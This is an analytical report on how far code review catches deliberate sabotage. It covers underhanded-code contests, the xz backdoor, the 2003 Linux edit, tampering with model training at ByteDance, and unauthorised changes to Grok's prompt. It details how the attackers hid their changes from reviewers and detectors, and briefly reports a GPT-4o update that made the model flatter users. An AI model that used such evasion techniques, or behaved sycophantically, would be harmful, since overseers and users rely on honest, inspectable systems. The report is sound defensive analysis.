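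People who write malicious code can design it to pass the checks they expect. According to the Underhanded C Contest's *2007* results, all the listed entries survive compiler warnings and look innocent in an editor that colours code. That year's task was to write an encryption program that secretly encrypts between 0.01% and 1% of files weakly. At the lowest rate, a test on 1,000 files would have about a one in ten chance of including a weak one. The tester would also have to recognise it, because weakly encrypted files still decrypted normally.

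To counter such authors, Wheeler suggests keeping the details of some checks private, so that an attacker can't rehearse against all of them. This is harder to do with an insider, who can usually see and run the company's own tools. Still, each additional check leaves an attacker fewer tricks. Wheeler points out that it is already difficult to write code that does one specific wrong thing while appearing to do the right thing.

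False alarms are the main drawback, and Wheeler didn't measure them. Many of the 40 programs also set off warnings about unrelated mistakes. Wheeler rightly didn't count these as catches, because a developer could fix those mistakes and leave the harmful part in place. Wheeler also cites Les Hatton, who applied a strict rulebook for C to real code and found that far too few of its alarms pointed to genuine problems. Defenders of the rulebook reply that it is meant to prevent errors, not find them. They would let a programmer use a dangerous construct only if it is necessary and safe, and if the programmer can quickly convince a colleague of both.

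This seems the right way to think about banned constructs when sabotage is possible. The author has to justify a strange macro or write the code another way, so the reviewer doesn't have to work out what the macro does or accuse anyone.

Reformatting likewise stops the author from controlling the code's layout. One survey cited by Wheeler found that 70% of code in the programming language Go already had the standard tool's format, but developers elsewhere may dislike what a formatter does to their code. Formatters can also have bugs, so Wheeler suggests compiling the code before and after formatting to confirm that its meaning hasn't changed. A company that automatically formats every change before review also avoids the huge diffs that come from reformatting old files.

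### What Solidity's developers changed

Solidity's developers used their contests to find weaknesses in the language. Many entries in 2017 redefined the language's built-in names. The developers had added warnings about this shortly before the contest and worked on extending them afterwards. Another common trick, which let money reach a program without passing through its accounts, was much harder to prevent by changing the language. Wheeler takes Solidity as a model because its developers blocked some tricks and told reviewers what to look for in others.

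The winning entry in the 2020 Underhanded Solidity Contest used special characters that reverse the direction of displayed text, so the reader saw two values in a different order from the one the compiler used. In Heintel (2020), *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest*, the judge Christian Reitwiessner explains that the language could rule this out, and urges the makers of editors and style checkers to flag it too. Both are better remedies than telling reviewers to be careful, because even a careful reviewer can't see the real order on the screen.

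The program that won the 2022 Underhanded Solidity Contest ran a currency exchange and appeared to guarantee users a week's notice before the administrator's fee could rise. In fact, the administrator could skip the wait and empty the exchange. All the code was visible, but none of the judges spotted the trick without the entrant's explanation, according to *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022* (Heintel, 2022). They did find at least seven lesser weaknesses in the program.

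The announcement names eight judges, all of whom knew that the program was malicious. The flaw depended on the order in which Solidity carries out two steps. Its documentation covers this order, but programmers hardly ever think about it. Adding reviewers helps least in such a case, because they all overlook the same thing. The judges were confident, however, that a good test would have found the flaw, as would a fuzzer, which runs a program on large numbers of varied inputs.

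Many winners of the cryptography contest used highly technical weaknesses in the encryption itself, which general rules about code would not address, so Wheeler concludes that specialists must review cryptographic code in depth. Automatic checks could still help by removing the simpler tricks, leaving the specialists more time to understand what the program does.

### Small changes and large ones

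In the Cisco study, Cohen calls 200 lines a good limit for one review, and Åkesson's program is a third of that length. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would finish it in ten minutes. Limiting every change to 200 lines would therefore not keep out a flaw like this one.

The contests' organisers still reward short entries, though, because hiding something in a long program is too easy. The winning program of 2007 lost points for its size because "you can hide more evil in more lines". In its rules for the 2024 contest, Solidity (2024) similarly warns entrants that a flaw is easy to hide in complex, badly written code and harder to hide in clean code. A diff of 4,000 lines has room for 60 copies of Åkesson's whole program. Limiting the size of changes therefore raises the skill an attacker needs, but doesn't make the attack impossible.

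In a long change, reviewers also rely more on the author's comments to decide what to read closely. Peter Jaric, who announced the winner of a JavaScript contest in 2015, admitted to finding it easier to skip code with a good comment above it. Wheeler describes a voting program whose comments gave a convincing reason for a step that had no real purpose. When sabotage is a concern, reading the code before the comments would be sensible.

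### No catch rate

None of these contests produced a catch rate. The judges were choosing winners, and the announcements don't record how many of them found each flaw or how long they spent looking. A winning entry is also the most deceptive of dozens, so it shows what a talented author can do but provides little evidence about the average saboteur.

Other differences from working life could make sabotage easier or harder to catch in a contest. Judges know that every entry is malicious and roughly what harm to look for, which should make them more successful than a reviewer who expects an honest change. They can also read the whole program, which is short. But a contest author doesn't have to answer a colleague's questions or get the code through a company's tests. Because there are no honest entries, the contests can't show how many innocent programs a suspicious judge would reject.

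The choice of language matters too. Craver picked C partly because it offers so many ways to go wrong. Languages such as Java rule out some of these, including most memory errors, but no language prevents underhanded code entirely. Wheeler opened an underhanded Python program in an editor that coloured code and comments differently, and didn't notice the clue this gave him.

Wheeler found the tricks easier to spot with practice, and suggests training reviewers on samples. The evidence that practice helped is weak, because the programs were sorted roughly from hardest to easiest. *Hack-a-Vote* (Bannet, Price and colleagues, 2004) describes a course exercise that could both train reviewers and measure their performance. Student teams at Rice University planted malicious code in a voting system and then searched their classmates' versions for it. A company could do the same with its own engineers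 and a copy of its own code, and count how often they found the planted code. The result would probably overstate how well they review ordinary changes, since everyone taking part would know there was something to find.

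## How did the xz backdoor pass review, and how was it found?

xz is a free compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. In February and March 2024, one of its two maintainers (the people who control a project's code and releases) published two versions with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run any command on many Linux servers without logging in. Unlike the judges of an underhanded-code contest, the people who used and packaged xz had no warning that it might contain malicious code.

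Review had little chance to stop the xz backdoor. As a maintainer, the attacker could add files without anyone's approval. The main part of the backdoor was in data files that people don't read, and the part that activated it existed only in the release artefact. An engineer found the backdoor while investigating why logins had become slow.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed xz's file format in the 2000s with help from others and continued to maintain the software as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs what happened next. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless change to the project's mailing list. Jia Tan then sent more changes, which still look fine in hindsight, and Collin began merging them in February 2022.

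That April, someone called Jigar Kumar started complaining that Collin was taking too long to accept Jia Tan's changes, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained a related project. Both then pressed Collin to hand over some of the work. Collin replied that long-term health problems, among other things, had limited how much attention he gave xz, and reminded them that it was a hobby. By the end of June he was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of these email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks the attacker probably invented these people to push Collin into sharing control.

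By the end of 2022, Jia Tan was merging changes directly. According to The Intercept (2024), a co-maintainer of xz didn't need anyone else's approval. Jia Tan published their first release in March 2023 and two days later took over as the contact for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs on huge numbers of varied inputs.

In June 2023 a newcomer, "Hans Jansen", contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later used as its entry point. Collin reworked it and Jia Tan merged the result. In July Jia Tan disabled the new feature in OSS-Fuzz's tests, giving a technical reason. Cox accepts that either step could have been innocent by itself.

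### The two releases

On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added several test files to xz, with the backdoor hidden inside them. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day. Two days later, Debian, one of the main Linux distributions (packaged versions of the operating system), added the release to its development version. Jia Tan also wrote privately to a Fedora developer to encourage Fedora to do the same.

Then the backdoor started to malfunction. On March 4, Red Hat's distributions began to report errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for memory errors. The errors pointed to the function the backdoor used to start. On March 8, Jia Tan published a fix that was only a distraction. The next day, Jia Tan made the real repair by replacing two test files, writing in the accompanying note that the originals contained random data and that the new ones would be easier to recreate. Version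 5.6.1 came out the same day.

The bug reports had helped the attacker improve the backdoor.

Hans Jansen reappeared on March 25 to ask Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and other accounts with no history joined in. Debian updated on March 27. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages using xz.

### Why reading the repository wasn't enough

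Anyone could read the source code in xz's repository, but distributions usually built xz from a release package, an archive that a maintainer prepares from the source and uploads. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that GitHub automatically generated archives of the repository for version 5.6.0, and that Jia Tan manually uploaded four more. The uploaded archives included an altered build script that was not in the repository. When a distribution built xz, the script extracted the hidden program from the test files and added it to the library that other software uses.

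The packaging tools add several standard build scripts, so an extra one in the package was not suspicious in itself. Jia Tan's was a modified copy of one of these. About a week earlier, Jia Tan had added the script's name to the list of files that the repository ignores. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* treats that change as an essential step in the attack. In a later review of the project's changes, posted on xz's website, Tukaani, Collin calls the entry correct because the tools generate a file of that name. Both descriptions seem right, so a careful reviewer would have had good reason to approve the entry.

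The test files were equally easy to explain, because a compression tool needs damaged and unusual files to check that it handles them safely. According to project notes written long before Jia Tan arrived, people had made many of these files by hand, and no better "source" for them existed. Someone opening a new one would therefore expect meaningless data.

Andres Freund, the engineer who exposed the backdoor, later remarked that version 5.6.0 didn't use the new files in any test. This wouldn't necessarily have alerted a reviewer, because Collin points out that xz's test script automatically tries every file in that folder, so a genuine test file could also have been added without its own test.

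The backdoor needed both hidden test files and a trigger to work. In a statement on Tukaani (2024), Collin says that the test files are harmless without the trigger, and that the trigger was never in the repository. Someone who understood every line of source code in the repository would still have missed the backdoor. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight malicious commits (recorded changes) by Jia Tan, with the rest looking like normal maintenance.

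### Which condition failed at each stage

At one stage or another, the attack defeated all three conditions for a catch: visibility, attention and recognition.

| Stage | What a reviewer could see | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, 2023 | A plausible speed improvement | Recognition: the change looked useful and did no harm alone |
| Test files, February and March 2024 | Unreadable data, merged by its author | Attention: nobody had to approve the files, and people don't read such data |
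| Release package | A repository without the altered script | Visibility: the trigger wasn't there |
| Sandbox check, February 2024 | One stray full stop in readable code | Attention or recognition |
| Adoption by distributions | The whole package, including the altered script | Attention: the script was one of several similar generated files |

Ordinary code review had a fair chance of catching the sabotage only at the sandbox check. This check was meant to find out whether a computer supported Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. A stray full stop in the check made it always fail, so the affected builds of xz went without that protection. The project's history lists Collin as the committer. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo, and Collin found no sign that anyone had forged entries in the history. Nobody has explained what the attacker wanted from the change,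 as it had no connection with the SSH backdoor. A test that the protection switched on would have found the fault more reliably than a second reviewer.

The distributions' packagers did have the altered script, but reading everything that changes between two releases is rarely practical. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) compared the versions of 13 programs included in successive releases of Debian and Ubuntu. The average difference ranged from about 1,600 lines for a small file server to more than two million for the programming language PHP. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about four hours to read the file server's changes and more than 5,000 hours to read PHP's.

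### Half a second too slow

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes several weeks of odd behaviour on computers running Debian's development version. Logins through SSH, the standard way to control a server remotely, were using a lot of processor time, and Valgrind was reporting errors. In Freund's measurements, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

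Freund recorded what the processor was doing and compared a slow run with a normal one to find where they diverged. This led him to xz's library, which SSH doesn't use directly. Debian and several other distributions modify SSH to work with systemd, the program that starts a computer's services, and systemd in turn relied on xz. The backdoor caused the delay by searching through tables of function names in memory each time SSH started. The search was for the function that checks a user's login key, so that the backdoor could intercept calls to it with its own code.

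The backdoor was hard to investigate. It stayed inactive under some debugging tools, and the slowdown disappeared when Freund first started SSH by hand. Freund initially suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, and only later realized that the problem was in xz's own release. In his message, Freund stressed that he is not a security researcher.

On March 28, Freund privately told Debian and a security list for Linux distributions about the backdoor. Debian went back to an older version of xz that day, and Freund told the public on March 29, 34 days after version 5.6.0 came out. Kaspersky's analysis on Securelist, *XZ backdoor story*, says that major distributors had shipped the backdoor in beta and experimental builds.

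### How much of this was luck?

The discovery of the xz backdoor owed a good deal to luck. A weakness in the attacker's work made logins slow, and nobody had set up a check for that. The person who noticed also had the skill and patience to trace a half-second delay through several layers of software, when most people would have put up with it.

However, development versions exist so that faults show up before most users get the software, and in this case they did. Valgrind, a tool that many developers already run, had picked up the problem by March 4, more than three weeks before Freund's report. The failure was that the explanation came from Jia Tan, the code's author. Having someone else find the cause of an unexplained error is a precaution that takes little effort, at least for the few components that could do the most damage.

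The attacker was also unlucky with systemd. On February 29, a developer proposed that systemd stop loading xz's library, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies. The project merged the change on March 5. Cox believes the change would have defeated the attack, and relays a suggestion that the attacker knew it was coming and rushed. Distributions that adopted the new systemd could have avoided the backdoor without learning it existed.

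Kokkonis and colleagues write that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects. The known attempts don't include any that nobody noticed, so we can't use them to tell how often backdoors go undetected.

### Since the discovery

Collin went through the project's changes one by one and released a clean version on May 29, 2024. Most of Jia Tan's work turned out to be sound, and some changes that outsiders had found suspicious had innocent explanations. Jia Tan had recorded one change under Collin's name because Collin had written much of it. People had also speculated about shortened instructions for reporting security problems, but Collin had asked for something similar. Readers who know that an author is malicious see signs of malice even in innocent changes, so it is risky to judge in hindsight what a reviewer should have spotted.

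xz's GitHub repository was unavailable for several days after the disclosure. This made it harder for the public to investigate, according to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, an entry in a catalogue of such attacks. Some distribution systems also struggled to go back to an older version. Collin has been writing an account of how the backdoor got in and what others can learn from it, but has said it is taking much longer than expected.

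Infected copies also remained available after the backdoor was removed from xz. *Persistent Risk*, published in August 2025 by the software security company Binarly, reports more than 35 infected images on Docker Hub, a public library of images (ready-made bundles of a program and the system files it needs). Twelve were Debian's own, and other people had built the rest on top of those. In four cases, the infected version was still the latest available.

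The true number is probably higher, because Binarly checked only a hand-picked list of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories. It looked only at images derived from Debian and didn't search for images built on the second group.

Binarly asked Debian to remove its backdoored images, but Debian left them up. According to Anvilogic, another security company, Debian cited their value as an archive and the low risk. An attacker would need the backdoor's private key and network access to an image that was running SSH. Binarly accepts that the danger is limited but objects to leaving a known backdoor where people can download it. Debian is probably right about the risk, but the images show that withdrawing a bad release doesn't remove the copies that others have already built into their software.

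### What the proposed checks would have shown

Comparing each release package with the repository would have exposed the altered script. That could have stopped the attack, because the test files do nothing without the script. But the list of differences would also have included the harmless scripts that packaging tools add. Someone would have had to check each script against its standard version, or recreate the package from the repository and investigate any mismatch. The comparison would not have revealed the problems in the test files or the sandbox check, because the repository contained them too.

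The operating systems Arch Linux and Haiku responded by building xz from the repository's source instead of the handmade package. Their users therefore get software built from source that reviewers can read, but the repository still contains files that nobody reads.

Checking signatures would not have revealed the backdoor, because Jia Tan made and signed the releases as a legitimate maintainer. Reproducible builds let independent parties confirm that the same source produces the same program. Here, they would have shown only that everyone got the same backdoored library from the same package.

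*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes separating the stages of a build, so that the stage that compiles the program can't open the test files. In its worked example, this keeps the xz backdoor out of the library, even if nobody finds or recognises the malicious code. It wouldn't have stopped the sabotage of the sandbox check, which used no test files.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes a certification scheme that includes a second person's approval and trial runs in an isolated environment. For xz, the approval would have offered limited protection because the second person would have been Collin, who was already short of time and had apparently missed the full stop. Collin would have seen unreadable test files with a believable explanation, and would have seen the altered script only if the approval also covered the release package. The trial runs might have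 caught the backdoor, but it checked its surroundings before acting, so a clean trial would have offered little reassurance.

Kokkonis and colleagues automate this kind of trial with a tool called Lily. It runs the new version of a program on generated inputs for ten minutes and records the kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. Lily raises an alarm when an input causes a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't make on the same input. The researchers tested it on 13 backdoors, ten of which were created for research. Lily caught them in 90% of runs on single commits and 83% of runs on whole releases. It also cut the code a person had to inspect to about a dozen lines or fewer, even when the releases differed by millions of lines.

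The researchers name three real attacks that Lily would probably have prevented, and xz isn't one of them. Lily can only detect backdoors that its generated inputs trigger, and the researchers cite xz's cryptographic check as an example of what can stop inputs from triggering one. In a sample of 337 commits, the generated inputs also reached only about 32% of the relevant lines on average, mostly because the projects' own test programs were incomplete.

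Lily raised a false alarm in 0.2% of runs on harmless commits and 4.3% of runs on harmless releases. At Google's pace of 20,000 changes a day, even the 0.2% rate would produce about 40 false alarms daily, in a year that might include no real attack. Twelve of the 17 false alarms on commits came from four very large merges in PHP, so large changes are difficult for this tool as well as for people.

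Reviewers can also use language models to inspect the compiled software. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) gave two models the compiled libraries from xz 5.6.0 and an earlier version, which differed in 79 functions. Both models ranked the malicious functions among the five most sensitive. GPT-5 classified the update as malicious, but the smaller GPT-5 mini classified it as benign when working from its own summaries. This check examines the code users will run, so it doesn't matter that the trigger was missing from the repository. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks because the models may have learned about this well-known backdoor in training.

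### The copy of Linux that didn't match

Comparing a copy with its source had already exposed an attack on Linux in 2003. Developers kept the official source of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in BitKeeper. BitKeeper's maker, BitMover, also maintained a copy in an older system, CVS, for people who preferred it. On November 4, someone edited the CVS copy directly under the name of a trusted developer, who denied involvement. The edit added two lines that looked like an error check but set a value instead of comparing values, the same trick Wheeler found in two contest entries. A program that made a certain unusual request would have gained full control of the computer.

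BitMover found the edit through a nightly check, according to McVoy (2003) in *BK2CVS problem*. Every night the company exported the official source, copied the updated files to the public server and compared checksums, short codes calculated from the files' contents. One file didn't match. Its latest entries also lacked the usual links to the official history, which suggested that someone had bypassed the normal route. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) and Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* attribute the discovery to the missing links, but in McVoy's account the checksum mismatch came first.

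McVoy had the file corrected within 24 hours and told the kernel's developers that it was "not a big deal". One of them asked to see the changed lines. When McVoy posted them, others realised they were a backdoor, and he admitted he had missed it. McVoy's comparison had therefore stopped an attack that he had looked at and not recognised.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, said the lines couldn't have reached an official release, because the people who merged changes didn't use the CVS copy. McVoy was less sure, since someone working from that copy might have unknowingly submitted the lines as part of another change.

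In 2003 the copy of the Linux source code was supposed to be identical to the original, so any difference was a reason to investigate. People expected xz's release package to differ from its repository, so an extra file gave little reason for suspicion. A company that wants the protection Linux had needs to eliminate the legitimate differences, or at least generate them automatically so that it can predict exactly what they should be.

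### The Minnesota patches

In 2020, the Linux kernel's reviewers again faced deliberately flawed changes, which University of Minnesota researchers submitted under false names and without the developers' consent for a study they later withdrew. Lu (2021), in *Statement from UMN Computer Science & Engineering*, reproduces a report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board and confirms its main findings. The researchers sent four changes for the study. One turned out to be valid, and the kernel's developers rejected the other three. Three changes are too few to estimate a catch rate, and the board's check of the university's earlier contributions is more informative. Of 435 commits, 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing and other developers had already fixed or reverted another 25. The university says it submitted its earlier work in good faith, so reviewers had apparently accepted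 at least 64 honest mistakes, about 15% of the total. The re-review took a lot of work, and a commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for helping.

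## What harmful changes have got into AI companies' systems?

The xz attacker could publish releases without anyone's approval, and whoever edited the Linux copy in 2003 avoided the normal route for changes. The two best-documented cases of deliberate changes at AI companies look similar, in that no public account of either describes a reviewer reading the harmful change and approving it. In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accused an intern of tampering with model training. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported unauthorised changes to the instructions of its chatbot Grok.

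Changes that caused harm by accident have got past the checks at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies took between three days and five weeks to withdraw them, often after users complained.

### The claim against ByteDance's intern

On October 18, 2024, a message spread through group chats on the Chinese app WeChat, claiming that an intern had planted destructive code in a leading technology company's model training. The code had supposedly affected more than 8,000 GPUs (the processors that train AI models) and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024).

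ByteDance responded the next day. It confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training, but called the figures "seriously exaggerated" and said that its large models, commercial projects and online services were unaffected. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports these denials, but the headline still puts the damage at $10 million, so people who read only that could take the rumour for fact.

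In an internal memo of November 5, ByteDance alleged that the intern, surnamed Tian, was unhappy with how it allocated resources, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The company said he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 and seriously disrupted one research project. It sued him for 8 million yuan (US$1.1 million), a further 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

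Mo and Goh of Reuters called such a large claim against an intern unusual. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the amount was in line with the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. If the experts are right, ByteDance put its loss at about a ninth of the figure in the headline.

The Beijing court awarded 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the main claim. The award was for breach of contract, and the court rejected the larger damages claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

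Accounts of the award differ slightly. Bloomberg, which saw a ruling, reported that Tian also had to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the two sums may overlap. The text of the judgment isn't public, so it's unclear what the court concluded about the extent of the tampering.

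### Three versions of the tampering

In 2024 Tian repeatedly denied involvement, according to ByteDance. In a podcast interview released on October 12, 2026, he admitted interfering with another intern's experiments and said it was wrong, but disputed most of the other claims. Some of his former colleagues have compiled a document accusing him of much more. The three versions below come from *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a comparison by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜.

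| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack training | Used a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs | Altered training software and a model file, and stopped jobs |
| Who was affected | One research project | One intern | Two projects, one of them a large team effort |
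| Why | Unhappy with the allocation of resources | To stop an intern who was taking other people's computing power | His own project was short of computing power |

All three have a stake in the outcome. ByteDance is suing Tian. Tian had just raised nearly $30 million for a new company when the interview came out. The former colleagues, whose own work was allegedly damaged, want investors to look into his past. 凤凰网科技 checked the online profiles of three people who vouched for the document and found that two were joint first authors on Goku, one of the two projects. Those two probably knew the project well, but that doesn't confirm each claim. No court is known to have ruled on the document's allegations.

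In every version, Tian deliberately interfered with a colleague's training work while he was an intern. How long this went on, how he did it and how many people it affected are still in dispute. The company has not confirmed an early press report that he exploited a weakness connected with Hugging Face.

### How colleagues found the altered code

The only detailed account of the discovery comes from the former colleagues. They say that Goku, which was developing a video-generation model, at first lost a training run every day or two and later could hardly keep one going for two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock and met every morning and evening to hand over the investigation.

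Training on many machines can fail for many innocent reasons. When only a few machines malfunction, engineers can't easily tell whether the hardware, the data, the settings or the code is at fault. Tian's colleagues say they suspected all of these before they suspected a person. They also say he was in the group chat where they discussed the faults and attended some of the meetings, so he knew what they were about to check. In the xz case, too, the people investigating strange errors relied on the attacker for an explanation.

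On July 30, 2024, a team member happened to notice odd changes to PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The team's leader asked Tian, who said he had only wanted to study the code. The team had no direct evidence, so it did not pursue the matter further that day. The next day another colleague found many suspicious files in Tian's personal folder, and the team matched them against the failures of previous months. ByteDance's security staff then questioned him.

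If this account is right, code review could not have caught the change on that machine, because the altered lines were in the installed copy of a library and no diff of the team's own code would have included them. The document also reproduces what it describes as a change Tian recorded in an internal code repository in March 2024, but 字母榜 doesn't mention any review of that change.

Comparing two files might have ended the trouble much earlier. According to the colleagues, the other project had a strange fault in the spring that disappeared when its engineers downloaded a fresh copy of a model file. The engineers didn't identify the cause at the time, but the colleagues' document says Tian had tampered with the old copy. Comparing the two copies would have shown that they differed, just as a nightly comparison exposed the altered Linux file in 2003. That would have ruled out much of the hardware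 and most of the code as the cause, though it wouldn't have shown who was responsible.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok answers questions on the social network X, so a bad change to its system prompt soon has visible effects. In February 2025, users noticed that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI admitted the change, blamed an employee who had worked at OpenAI, and removed the instruction. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote on X that the employee had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it, which would mean that nobody reviewed it.

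The second change was much easier to notice. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone altered the prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Users complained, and *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern the same day.

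xAI published an explanation on the evening of May 15. By then it had investigated and reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The change therefore lasted less than two days. This is a poor guide to how long a subtler one would last, because few faults are as obvious as a chatbot that answers a question about baseball with a speech about South Africa.

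In the statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. It didn't name the person, explain how they had done it or give a motive. VentureBeat suggested the change might have been a political stunt, a protest by an unhappy employee or a failed experiment. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" was to blame, but a chatbot has no independent knowledge of who edited its prompt. Some people still quoted its answer as if it were a confession.

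The change may also have had effects that its author didn't intend. On May 15, Grok's output cast doubt on the accepted number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The temporary prompt reportedly included a general instruction to distrust mainstream accounts, and The Decoder suggested this might have affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust too. However, the text of that prompt came from Grok's own output, and xAI had not confirmed the connection.

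### Did xAI's new measures work?

xAI promised three things in May 2025. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers day and night. The second promise implies that at least one employee had been able to make such a change alone.

xAI published Grok's prompts, which gives outsiders a chance to spot a bad instruction, but only if the published text matches what Grok is using and the harm is in the prompt. The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. Further training or a change in the web pages Grok found could have caused the shift. When someone asked for openness about these influences too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

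Within two months of these measures, on the night of July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that supplied instructions to Grok on X. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. In its apology, xAI said that the faulty update had been active for 16 hours and that the underlying language model was not the cause.

xAI didn't describe the July update as unauthorised, so the incident doesn't prove that another employee had evaded review. But it doesn't reflect well on the new measures. If colleagues reviewed the update, they didn't foresee what it would do. If they didn't review it, the extra checks failed to cover code that could change Grok's instructions. And a team that watches a public chatbot around the clock should be able to stop it from praising Hitler in much less than 16 hours.

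It is harder for outsiders to establish whether an employee acting alone can still change a prompt. A long period without another scandal would be encouraging, but it could also mean that nobody had tried.

### How long accidental changes last

Companies have disclosed more about their mistakes. These disclosures are useful because they include dates, and because an accidental fault can produce the same symptoms as a deliberate one.

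On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes to the model's training, including a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful by itself, and the update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users.

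Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had only this impression to go on, and the company went ahead because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. Within two days of the release, OpenAI decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt as a stopgap and began restoring the old version on April 28.

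Anthropic took longer to deal with three faults in the systems that run its Claude models, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. Another occasionally made the model produce characters from the wrong language, such as Thai in an English answer. The third began when new code for choosing the model's next word exposed a hidden bug in a compiler.

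At first, the fault misdirected 0.8% of requests to one model. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, and at the worst hour two days later, 16% of requests were misdirected. A reviewer could have understood every line of that change and still approved it, because the harm came from a fault that was already elsewhere in the system.

The table adds two of the changes in Anthropic's 2026 account of its coding assistant. The days run from when each change took effect to when the company started to withdraw or fix it.

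| Change | Took effect | Withdrawn or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o training update | April 25, 2025 | April 28 | 3 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Claude server settings that caused wrong characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Claude code for choosing the next word | August 25, 2025 | September 4 to 12, depending on the model | 10 to 18 |
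| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude's coding assistant | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Instructions to make the coding assistant less wordy | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

The lower reasoning effort was a deliberate product decision, so Anthropic's 34 days include time spent deciding whether to reverse it. In the other cases, much of the delay was spent working out what was wrong. Anthropic's three faults in 2025 overlapped and affected users in different ways, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The company's own tests missed the decline in quality that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

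Sabotage would probably go unnoticed for longer than these companies' mistakes did. Every fault in the table affected ordinary use, so large numbers of customers had a reason to complain. They would have no such reason if a backdoor acted only under conditions its author chose. The table also omits faults that nobody has noticed, so the typical harmful change may last longer than the ones listed.

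Research models have far fewer users who could report a problem. The tampering at ByteDance may have continued for up to two months if the company's dates are right, or for more than four by the colleagues' account, even though the people affected were experts who had every reason to find the cause.

### Why so few deliberate cases are public

No insider at ByteDance or xAI is publicly known to have hidden a harmful change in a large diff and had a reviewer approve it, which would be the most direct test of code review. Such attacks may still happen at AI companies without becoming public.

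A case of sabotage becomes public only if someone notices the harm, recognises it as deliberate and tells outsiders, and any of these steps can fail. A well-hidden change may do damage that nobody traces back to it. Engineers who find the faulty lines may reasonably take them for a mistake and correct them without investigating further.

Companies also have little incentive to announce that an employee sabotaged them. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but confirmed this publicly only in October, after the rumours had spread. The account of how colleagues found the code reached the press two years later, during a public argument about the intern's new company. xAI could not easily have hidden what happened with Grok, because everyone using X could see the results.

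The absence of known cases is strong evidence against such attacks only if most of them would become public, and the ByteDance episode gives little reason to think they would. Suppose five attacks had taken place, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the figure would be only 3%.

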